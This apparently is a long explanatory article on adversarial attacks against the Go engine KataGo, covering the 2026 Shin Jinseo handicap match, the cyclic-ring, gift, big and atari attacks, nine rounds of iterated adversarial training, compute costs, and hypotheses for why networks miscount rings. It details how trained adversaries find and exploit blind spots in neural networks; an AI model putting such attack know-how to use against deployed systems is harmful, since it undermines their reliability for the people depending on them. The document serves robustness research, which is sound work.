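KataGo also has a mode for handicap games, which according to Morse was turned down for this match. KataGo trains for that mode by playing a copy of itself that searches more against a copy that searches less. The copy that searches more learns aggressive moves that its opponent is unlikely to answer correctly. In its normal mode, KataGo chooses moves on the assumption that replies will be as good as its own, so it is unlikely to set traps for a person. Efimenko (2026) explains in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, an online course on the match, that the handicap and the extra time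 were meant to make the chances roughly equal, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported the results of the three games. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) covers the first, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) covers the second, and *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) covers the third.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
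|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The Chinese report counts 299 moves in the second game, but agrees on the margin.

In the opening of the first game, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. According to Morse, Shin took this to mean that KataGo would play moves meant to exploit him rather than the best moves, and he played too defensively. Later he felt he had to make up for it, started a fight in the centre and lost.

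For the second game, Shin prepared a famous joseki, a standard sequence of moves in a corner, that fills an unusually large part of the board and so left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo's own analysis. The memorised sequence helped him, but it didn't decide the game. KataGo attacked aggressively in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that for a while he thought he was losing.

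서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the win in the deciding game to a strategy of securing territory and avoiding fights. The cyclic attack does nearly the reverse, giving away territory to capture one huge group. None of these accounts mentions a captured ring, and the margins don't suggest one. The adversary's captures often led to wins by 50 to 130 points, whereas Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points after starting about 18 points ahead.

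News coverage sometimes obscured these conditions. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. Shin had already beaten it two days earlier, and Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap by 2023. The Segye Ilbo report on the second game made the narrower claim that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, with two stones.

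### The distance between ordinary strength and the blind spot

KataGo lost the second and third games but, by Morse's estimate of the handicap, made up about 14 points in the second and 7 in the third. These figures are an imperfect measure of skill, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety. Even so, the strongest human player, with hours to think, lost ground to a program that had 20 seconds a move. Morse notes that the third game, taken at face value, would mean Shin could have kept an even game close if he had moved first and White had received no compensation, but doubts it.

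Most professionals would need more help than Shin had. Morse estimates that FineArt wins around 90% of its casual online games when it gives professionals two stones, and slightly fewer against the very best. Those games allow one minute a move, and FineArt is a different engine, so they are only a rough guide to KataGo. Three games are also too few to settle the matter, since two wins out of three are compatible, at the 95% level, with any true win rate from about 9% to 99%.

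Handicaps allow a rough comparison of Shin's and Pelrine's results. If two stones are worth one and a half free moves, or about 18.5 points, then nine stones are worth eight and a half free moves, or roughly 105 points if each free move is worth the same. Shin, the world's best player, started 18.5 points ahead in ordinary play and won two games out of three, while Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the cyclic attack to win from around 105 points behind. The difference is over 120 of the 361 points on the board.

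The second figure comes from a single game, and the value of a free move surely changes as stones accumulate, so the total could be far off. But the cyclic attack almost certainly helps, since Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the KGS bot without a handicap, and a 6-dan amateur playing normally would expect to lose nearly all of them.

In Morse's opinion, Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and KataGo's advantage was its judgement of which of two very different positions was worth more. This is one teacher's reading of three games, but if it is right, the ability that puts KataGo ahead of the best human is the same one that fails when a large group forms a ring. Morse adds that when KataGo misreads whether a group will live, the position is usually very complicated. The rings in the cyclic attack are an exception, because a competent amateur can count them.

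However, Pelrine and Shin played different versions of KataGo. The program's developer had begun training it on positions from the cyclic attack more than three years before the Seoul match. Shin did not need to test whether that training had worked, and his games do not show how the 2026 version would have handled a cyclic group.

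## Retraining Go engines against the attack

Rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo may misjudge them only because it has trained on so few. If so, an engine that trains on some rings should learn to handle others that were not in its training. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions with rings to the program's training in December 2022. Researchers have since attacked the retrained networks and run more intensive training of their own.

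### Practice positions in self-play

Wu's method is known as positional adversarial training. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu explains that a small share of self-play games now start with cyclic groups already on the board. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns as usual from the result and its own search, without anyone labeling the cyclic groups or telling the network which side should win.

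According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of games initially started from positions that Wu wrote by hand to resemble the original adversary's attack. Online players kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

These practice games were a small part of KataGo's training. Between the last network before the change and the strongest one of December 2023, training used about 10,400 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by an Nvidia V100 chip). If practice games took as much computing as other games, they used only about 20 to 50 of those days.

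Even so, they largely stopped the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' project website, reports tests of the May 2023 network, after five months of adversarial training. Playing without search, it beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). The 2022 network, also playing without search, had lost every game.

Wang's team then resumed training the old adversary against the new network. After 168 million more training steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games (17.5%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 33%) when it used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

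### The continuous and big attacks

Tseng's team next attacked the December 2023 network. They took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for several more months, switching to newer versions of KataGo as they came out. The resulting "continuous adversary" won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the team suspects that KataGo's training had made many other shapes ineffective.

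In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%.

The team trained the 2023 attacker further, this time against the May 2024 network. This took only 293 GPU-days and produced the big adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024 visits. Its win rate was still climbing when the team stopped the run to save computation.

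The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary won less often, even though it had trained to beat networks of that period. The weakness to large rings was therefore already present in December, but the continuous adversary had not found it.

### The gift attack

Tseng's team hoped to find a different attack on the December 2023 network, so they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. The resulting gift adversary did find a different attack, and it won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the team's superhuman threshold of 64.

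The attack depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier board position. These games use positional superko, which forbids repeating an arrangement of stones regardless of whose turn it is. Situational superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move as before.

The diagram below shows three neighbouring points beside an adversary group that should die. V marks a victim stone, A an adversary stone, and a dot an empty point. The adversary's stones border the left and middle points, and the victim's stones border the right one.

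```
1. Before the gift                  .  V  .
2. Victim plays on the left         V  V  .
3. Adversary captures both stones   .  .  A
4. Victim recaptures (illegal)      .  V  .
```

The recapture in the last row would restore the position in the first, so positional superko forbids it. Situational superko would allow it, because the victim was to move in the first row and the adversary would be to move after the recapture. Since the victim has to play elsewhere, the adversary fills the middle point and turns the left one into an eye. The adversary's group is now safe if it has another eye.

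The victim had no reason to play on the left. Playing on the right would have connected its stone and prevented the eye. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain nothing even without superko.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's site, describes a sample game. By move 24, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98%. At move 206 it began giving away pairs of stones, harmlessly at first. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so that any further pair given away there would save the adversary's group. KataGo gave away a pair there at move 344 and another on the left side at move 366, and lost the game as a result.

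In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when Wu switched between versions of the superko rule, although the rule is one of the network's inputs. Wu notes that the choice of version almost never matters, and that similar shapes occur in real games where a different order of moves makes them harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network generalised from those cases to the rare one where the rule decides the result.

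The gift attack exploits an error only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The team did not report training a new gift attacker against that network, so the result shows only that KataGo can now stop the original.

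### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Cyclic-group positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's training, and Wu had chosen them by hand. Tseng's team therefore tried training much more heavily against the attack, using a method they call iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten, and had it play 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Once the network's win rate levelled off, they froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this cycle nine times.

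With 256 visits, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker it had trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were otherwise poor players.

The attackers responded by changing the ring. In the first round, the attacker put a small living group inside and led the network to give the ring an eye. In the second, the inside group was very large. In rounds four to six, the attacker claimed territory of its own and let the network invade and cut off part of it. In rounds seven and eight, it built the inside group around kos, shapes in which the two sides could take turns capturing a single stone forever if the rules allowed it. In the ninth, it tended to use a diamond of four stones.

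The ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team ran out of computation before it could train a tenth defence, which might well have stopped this attacker. But the ninth attacker also beat the networks from every earlier round, including three that had looked fairly secure. Tseng and colleagues think those three looked safer than the rest only because the attackers in those rounds had got stuck on poor strategies.

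The final network was also weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits on each side, it lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. Some of this weakness may come from other simplifications the team made, such as training on a single set of rules. Wu had kept the share of practice positions much lower in KataGo's official training, where general strength is the main goal.

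### The atari attack

The ninth attacker descended from the eight before it, so the team also trained another attacker that had never faced the intermediate networks. Like the gift adversary, it started from the early version that did not yet capture rings. It still learned a cyclic attack. The team named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, one move from capture.

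Its rings contain bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects the pairs by playing on the other. Players normally regard this as a strong shape, but the group may lose a liberty each time the owner connects.

In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding such a ring. At move 217 it began threatening to split the joints. The defending network connected at moves 218 and 220, reducing the ring's liberties each time, and made the fatal mistake at move 222. The attacker captured the whole ring on the next move. The network could have saved the ring by capturing some of the attacker's stones that were in atari.

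The atari adversary won 81% of its games when the defending network used 512 visits. Training it took just under 5% as much computation as training the defending network. After 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, a rate the original adversary took longer to reach against undefended KataGo. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. A second new attacker, which passes on its first few turns, showed a similar drop, from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096.

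These low figures could mean that nine rounds of practice made the network hard to attack when it searches deeply, or only that training stalled for these two attackers. The original adversary also stalled for a long time before it began to beat deep search, so a plateau in training is weak evidence that the network is hard to attack. The ninth attacker's 42% at 65,536 visits shows that the network still had weaknesses at that depth, whether or not a new attacker would learn to exploit them.

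### Attacks by hand on the retrained network

Pelrine, who had beaten earlier engines with the original attack, learned the new attacks from the adversaries' games and tried them on the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training* reports that the gift attack succeeded when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo never offered the stones.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts at the continuous attack to win at 512 visits. In the failed games, KataGo responded to the danger in time. In the successful one, Pelrine disguised the decisive threat. The move threatened to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to the ring, which was valuable in its own right, but it also took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let the tail go and then played elsewhere, when it could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside.

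The big attack was much easier. Pelrine won at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

A year of training against the attack had therefore made KataGo harder to beat by hand with one kind of ring, but the improvement may have been much smaller against another kind. Each of these results is a single win, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

### Variants that are no harder for people

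Tseng and colleagues propose a test they call human robustness to compare the defended networks with people. In this test, an observer who knows how the game will go can hand some of the engine's decisions to an ordinary competent player, without telling the player what is coming. The engine fails if the player would consistently and deliberately do much better.

All the defended networks failed. In the main cyclic attacks, the defender could capture the adversary's group inside the ring before losing the ring, because the inside group has few liberties and no way to gain more. The researchers judge that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time, and that someone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. A trial with amateurs would be stronger evidence than this judgement, but the reasoning is easy to check on the board.

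In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu partly defends the networks by pointing out that fights involving rings vary enormously. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and there may be kos or even a second ring within the first. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. An engine that misjudges some ring fights therefore does not necessarily lack the concept, since people would misjudge some too.

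But the attackers did not need the difficult cases. Wu agrees that the remaining errors include positions people consider simple. KataGo handles a wide variety of ordinary races, but little of that skill seems to carry over when one of the groups forms a ring. After retraining on some rings, the networks improved on those examples and on some similar ones, but still failed after changes that make little difference to a person.

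### The cost of attack and defence

The table gives the main results. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, with that used to train the network it faced.

| Network | Attacker | Network's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
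| May 2023 | Retuned original | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
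| After nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

Tseng and colleagues give a lower figure for the original adversary than Wang and colleagues do (10% rather than 14%) because the two papers estimate the computation differently.

The defences made attacks less reliable. No later attacker has done as well against a defended network at high visits as the original adversary did against the undefended one. More search still helped the defended networks, but they needed a larger increase to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of themselves with a fixed search budget.

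Tseng and colleagues say that attacks also came to require more computation. The total behind each successful cyclic attack on KataGo's official networks rose from about 2,200 GPU-days for the original adversary to between 3,400 and 4,500 for its successors. KataGo's own training total grew too, so the attacks still took around a tenth as much computation as the training. Updating an existing adversary took far less. The big adversary needed 293 additional GPU-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train the network it beat.

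Defending against a known attack takes even less compute. Over the nine rounds, the team used 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on attack, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. Finding new attacks was therefore the bottleneck. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of them might make a Go engine fully secure. Their proposals include generating attacks with less compute, training against a more diverse population of opponents, and building engines that keep learning during an attack.

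The experiments neither confirm nor rule out this hope. Nine rounds cover very little of the variety that Wu describes, so the failure of the ninth defence is little evidence of what a thousand rounds would achieve. But there was no sign that new rings were running out. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the problem either, since an engine that Tseng's team built on a vision transformer also lost to a cyclic attack.

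### Networks released since May 2024

No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against a KataGo network from after May 2024. KataGo released the first of a larger and stronger series of networks on 2 May 2024, according to its news log, but Tseng's team did not test that series because their attack software would have needed substantial changes. KataGo has since released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention cyclic groups.

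The closest later experiment used a different engine. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates transformer layers with conventional ones, and finds that the cyclic adversary beats it less often. The test used an existing adversary, though, and KataGo's retrained networks had also held up well against existing adversaries before new ones beat them.

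Wu gave the most recent assessment in *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an interview published in March 2026 by Go Magic, a Go teaching site. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, and expects that some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will still make the network fail.

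## Why Go networks misjudge a ring of stones

An engine that has trained on many rings and still fails on new ones probably relies on a rule that doesn't fit rings in general. In early 2023, soon after practice positions entered KataGo's training, Wu suggested that this rule might be a learned way of counting that is right for almost every group in Go but counts too much when a group closes on itself.

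### How a network can count one eye twice

KataGo's networks were convolutional at the time. A convolutional network keeps a set of numbers for every point on the board, and each layer updates a point's numbers using only the previous numbers at that point and the points around it. Information therefore moves one point per layer, and the two ends of a long group can affect each other only after many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

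To judge whether a group will live, the network needs totals for the whole group, such as its number of eyes or liberties. Wu suggests that it gets them by passing partial totals from stone to stone. In Wu's example, a stone has one liberty of its own, to the north. A count of 3 liberties arrives from the east and a count of 1 from the west, so the network sends 4 on to the west and 2 on to the east. Adding the two incoming counts to the stone's own liberty gives 5 for the group.

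A small model shows where this goes wrong. Take a chain of twelve stones, numbered in order, and let $e_i$ be 1 if stone $i$ borders an eye and 0 if it doesn't. Let $R_i(t)$ be the count at stone $i$ after $t$ layers from the lower-numbered side, and $L_i(t)$ the count from the higher-numbered side, each including the stone's own eye. Then

$$R_i(t+1) = e_i + R_{i-1}(t), \qquad L_i(t+1) = e_i + L_{i+1}(t)$$

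and the number of eyes counted at stone $i$ is $R_i(t) + L_i(t) - e_i$. The subtraction is there because both counts include the stone's own eye. All counts start at zero.

Suppose the group is a chain of twelve stones, just enough to form a ring around a two-by-two space, and has a single eye, next to stone 1. If the chain is open, stones 1 and 12 are its ends, and no counts reach them from beyond the chain. If it is closed, stone 12 touches stone 1, and the counts keep travelling around the ring.

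| Layer | Open chain, stone 1 | Open chain, stone 7 | Ring, stone 1 | Ring, stone 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

On the open chain, the eye count at stone 7 reaches 1 in layer 7 and stays there. On the ring, information about the same eye reaches stone 7 from both sides at once, so the network counts it as two eyes. Since two eyes make a group permanently safe, the network would rate this group as alive even though it has only one eye and the opponent can capture it. The harm from counting liberties twice is harder to predict, because a group with many liberties and no eyes can still die if the stones around it are safe.

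The network learns each layer separately, so in principle it could stop passing counts on after a certain layer. But no single cut-off works for both the open chain and the ring, because an eye at one end of the chain takes twelve layers to register at the other end, while the ring's double count begins in layer 7.

The model is much simpler than a real network, which doesn't work in whole numbers. KataGo's networks also aren't purely local. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu explains that every layer of AlphaZero's original network was purely local, and that one of the first improvements Wu tried was a way to gather information from the whole board in a single layer. This helps the network judge things like who is ahead. But a summary of the whole board doesn't obviously show which distant stones belong to the same group, so the network may still have to count along the group point by point.

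Counting the empty points next to a group correctly requires a record of what has already been counted. Wu contrasts two definitions that a network might learn. The first is the size of the set of empty points next to the group. The second is a running sum that goes from stone to stone without turning back, with a deduction when the group borders the same empty point from several sides. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second takes less memory to compute. Programmers make the same mistake when their code follows links without marking the places it has already visited, which works on anything that branches like a tree but repeats endlessly on a loop.

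Small rings should cause no trouble. Every one-point eye has a ring of stones around it, so the network has to recognise small rings to count eyes, and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason, so the shortcut almost always works. Wu, posting as lightvector, also noted that eyes that would normally be false can be real in a ring, so a group whose eyes the network has overcounted is often alive anyway.

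Wu thought this explanation was more than 70% likely to be broadly right, meaning that the main cause is the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples, even if some details are wrong. Wu was more guarded in the 2026 interview, saying that people are not entirely sure why networks make this error.

### Opening the ring

Wu gave the 70% estimate in reply to a sceptic who doubted that counting could fully explain the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems that also involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success with them supports the hypothesis.

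Wu had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. This removed the misjudgement across many positions. It didn't seem to matter whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside. Besides Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, Wu tried ring positions on MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, which also misjudged them badly. Wu gives no error rates for these trials, but the results agree with the one-stone comparisons by Wang's team.

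The edits are good evidence that the closed loop triggers the error, but weaker evidence that the network is counting. A network that had learned that large rings usually live would make the same mistake and recover in the same way when the ring was broken. Training would favour that rule if most of the few rings in the training games did live. The two explanations differ on rings with no eyes. Counting around such a ring repeatedly would still give zero eyes, so the network could overcount only the liberties. A network using the rule would be as likely to judge this ring alive as any other large ring. Comparing rings with no eyes to rings with one, while keeping their liberties equal, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

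In the Go Magic interview, Wu mentions another shortcut, which people also use. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to a one-point eye away from the edge, the eye is usually false. The rule fails for a two-headed dragon, the ring that lives on two apparently false eyes. But this mistake makes a ring look weaker than it is, whereas KataGo lost to the adversary because it rated doomed rings as safe. The diagonal rule may well explain some wrong estimates of living rings, but double counting fits the attack better.

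### Layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for closed and broken rings in otherwise almost identical positions. A convolutional layer's activations are arranged in channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board.

The two positions in the illustrated pair differ by one stone. The network's activations for them are fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differ strongly at layer 26. Earlier layers showed no comparable trend.

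The team then gave the position with the closed ring to two networks, the 2022 one that the adversary had beaten and a later one that had trained on ring positions. The networks differed at the same few channels as before, and retraining had changed the response there in much the same way as removing the ring had. The match is notable because nothing in the training singled out those channels.

The late onset adds little support for Wu's hypothesis. It fits the hypothesis, because counts need many layers to travel around a large ring, but almost any calculation that recognises a large shape would finish late in a network that works outwards from each point. The comparison also doesn't show whether the channels cause the misjudgement or result from it. They might carry an inflated count, a signal that a loop exists, or the conclusion, reached elsewhere in the network, that the group is safe.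 A more direct test would be to copy the channels' values from the broken-ring position into the network while it evaluates the closed ring. If the estimate for the closed ring then became correct, those channels would be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues claim only that the channels are linked to the weakness, and treat the finding as a lead for further work.

Nobody in the discussion of Wu's hypothesis could name a network in which someone had traced the counting. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the thread that one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. Du thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

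### An engine without convolutions

If convolutions cause the error, an engine without them should judge rings better. In 2023 Wu had no prediction about this and knew of nobody who had tried it. Tseng and colleagues then built such an engine on a vision transformer. Transformers use attention, which lets each point draw on information from any other point on the board within a single layer. The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days by a method close to KataGo's. It learned only from its own games, so it can't have copied the error from a convolutional network's games.

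The engine was strong enough for the test to be meaningful. *Vision transformer*, a page on the attackers' project website, estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, about the level of the best professionals. With twice as many visits, the engine won two of three games against professionals, beating the 7-dan Yilun Yang by 12 points and splitting two games with the 4-dan Ryan Li.

At 65,536 visits, the engine still lost 78% of its games against a version of the original adversary that Tseng's team had retrained against it. In one sample game, the adversary finished its bait in the centre by move 49, and the engine completed the ring around it at move 248. Seven moves later the engine captured the stones inside, which should have helped it. But the adversary played back into the empty space, built a new inner group there, and captured the ring at move 335. Pelrine also beat the engine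 by hand at the same search setting.

Tseng and colleagues also ran the original adversary against this network without retraining it, and it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. These wins suggest that the weakness is not peculiar to this network, as it could have been if only a retrained adversary had won. The engine is weaker at that setting than in its professional games, but the adversary, which loses to novices, still should not have won any. The network even misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where no point is far from any other.

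According to the project's website, this rules out convolutions as the root cause. The result shows that an engine can have the weakness without convolutions, but they may still contribute to the errors of KataGo and the other convolutional engines. Attention gives the network direct access to information about distant stones, but the network still has to determine which stones belong to the same group. It could learn to do so by adding up partial totals, with the same flaw. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

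The engine's loss to Li suggests that training is a cause. According to *Vision transformer*, the engine went wrong in the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner sequence that had troubled earlier engines. KataGo had overcome this by training on hand-made positions, which the new engine's training did not include. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the second game, and the engine won. So a different type of network, trained in much the same way, seems to have acquired a second known weakness of older engines. But this is only one game, and the flying dagger is hard for people too.

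### A hybrid that loses less often

A different experiment seems at first to contradict this one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares an entirely convolutional network of ten blocks with ResTNet, a network in which three of the ten blocks are transformers. Both learned from the same million games, played by people ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Go server Tygem.

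The researchers started new games from positions that already contained a ring pattern, taken from 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. Each network played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each position. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% of games against the hybrid.

They also had each network predict who would own every point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. The worst possible error is 4, and a network that answered 0 everywhere, favoring neither player, would score 1 if every point ended up with an owner. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong much of the time. The hybrid did far better, but on average no better than answering 0 everywhere. Its errors may be concentrated in some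 positions, however. A network that was completely wrong on about 27% of positions and completely right on the rest would also score 1.07, and the hybrid lost close to 27% of its games.

These results are compatible with those of Tseng's team because the two experiments measured different things. ResTNet faced an old adversary that had never trained against it. The vision transformer also did well against that adversary, losing only 2.5% of games, but it lost 78% to the retrained version despite searching 128 times as much. The transformer's 2.5% isn't comparable with ResTNet's 23.91%, because the transformer's games began on an empty board, where a ring might never form, while ResTNet's began with the pattern in place.

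The ResTNet experiment, unlike Tseng's, compares its network with a convolutional one that has the same number of blocks and was trained on the same games. This makes it the better evidence that attention helps, although Tseng's experiment provides better evidence that attention is not enough. Tseng and colleagues describe an early version of the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

Relying too much on attention may even make a network weaker. In the ResTNet study's trials on a 9-by-9 board, an all-transformer network won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for an all-convolutional network and 60.8% for the best mixture of the two. Most local fights in Go depend on the neighbouring points, so a network that processes those points first has an advantage.

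### Ladders

Rings are not the only long-range pattern that gives networks trouble. Beginners learn early to read a ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board:

```
.  B  B  .  .  .
B  W  W  B  .  .
.  B  W  W  B  .
.  .  B  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

White's four stones have one liberty left, directly below the rightmost stone. If White extends there, the group has two liberties, and Black fills one. The chase continues in the same zigzag to the edge, where White runs out of liberties and loses the whole group. If a white stone stands in the path, the group can connect to it and escape, so the result may depend on one stone on the far side of the board.

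In the lightvector post, Wu had compared the two patterns as things that AlphaZero-style engines often misjudge. KataGo gets help with ladders. Wang and colleagues explain that its developer wrote code that marks the stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, and the network receives those marks as part of its input.

The ResTNet researchers tested how much their two networks had learned about ladders without such help. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal numbers whether the fleeing group would escape. This could work only if those numbers contained information about the ladder. On 166,500 ladders that it had not trained on, the extra output's accuracy was 59.15% with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the hybrid. Half the groups escaped, so a coin toss would get 50%, but the researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it was too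 close to the middle of the scale.

Ladders help separate the effects of rarity and network design because they are common. The researchers collected 1,655,000 of them from their million games. By Wu's estimate, large rings that aren't already safe appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the networks were trained on at least 1,600 ladders for every such ring. The convolutional network still read ladders poorly. A shortage of examples can't explain this, and the improvement with attention suggests that the network's design does. The same design limitation presumably makes rings harder to judge, in addition to their rarity. The comparison is inexact because a ladder involves a long sequence of moves, while a ring can be judged from the stones already on the board. Both networks were also small.

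### Scarce examples and practice against a copy

Since convolutions have been ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An engine that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgments. If it wrongly evaluates rings as safe, neither side tries to capture them, so the rings survive and the game results reinforce the error. Search can correct the error only if it happens to look far enough ahead to find the capture.

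The ResTNet experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary to produce this weakness, although it was designed for a different purpose. The study's convolutional network learned only from games between people, but it was still confidently wrong about rings and lost 70% of its games to the attack. A ten-block network is weak by KataGo's standards, so it might fail for different reasons. Still, researchers have now found the weakness in the vision transformer, which has no convolutions, and in a network trained without self-play.

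Both networks did have few rings in their training data. Wu points out that human games contain hardly any. A notable one comes up only every few years in top professional play, and Go commentators tend to treat it as news. Wu also had more direct evidence that the shortage mattered. Within two months of the first practice positions, KataGo's estimates and preferred moves had changed dramatically in many ring positions and were still improving.

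Scarcity of examples explains why the network didn't learn about rings at first, but not why KataGo, once it had examples, learned so narrowly that new attackers could win with rings that people find equally easy. Wu's hypothesis offers a possible reason. To count correctly on every ring, the network would have to keep track of what it has already counted, which is a different and more demanding method. An easier way to satisfy the training is to keep the old method and learn to discount its answer on rings that look like the practice positions, but this would fail on rings that look different.

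One commenter in the thread with Wu imagined how a bad design and self-play might reinforce each other. Suppose an attacker uses rings in the top left to beat a network that can't recognise rings in general. The network learns to guard against them there. When the attacker moves to the top right, the network learns to guard against rings there and forgets the top left. This could continue around the board for ever. Tseng's nine rounds of attack and defence went partly like this, since the attackers kept changing the ring. But the network kept beating the earlier attackers, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a training window long enough to include games from every previous round. Narrow defences and the many other rings available are enough to explain why the attacks kept working, even without forgetting.

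On this evidence, scarce data is the best-supported cause of the original error. The network's design affects how bad the error is, and probably how widely the network generalizes from each new example. The evidence for self-play as a separate cause is weaker, because its clearest contribution is that it produces so few rings, and rings are also rare in human games.

### KataGo's own transformers

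KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 could provide a much larger test. In the project's news log, the developers announced the first official release that supports transformers on 29 July and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August they uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and began moving self-play over to them. On 15 September they reported in the log that training was fast and healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

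None of these entries mentions cyclic groups. General strength is a poor predictor of whether a network misjudges them, since each generation of KataGo was stronger than the last and cyclic attacks still worked. To compare convolutional networks and transformers fairly, researchers would need to train one of each on the same games to similar strength, then train a new attacker against each.

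## Why search and evaluation miss a fortress

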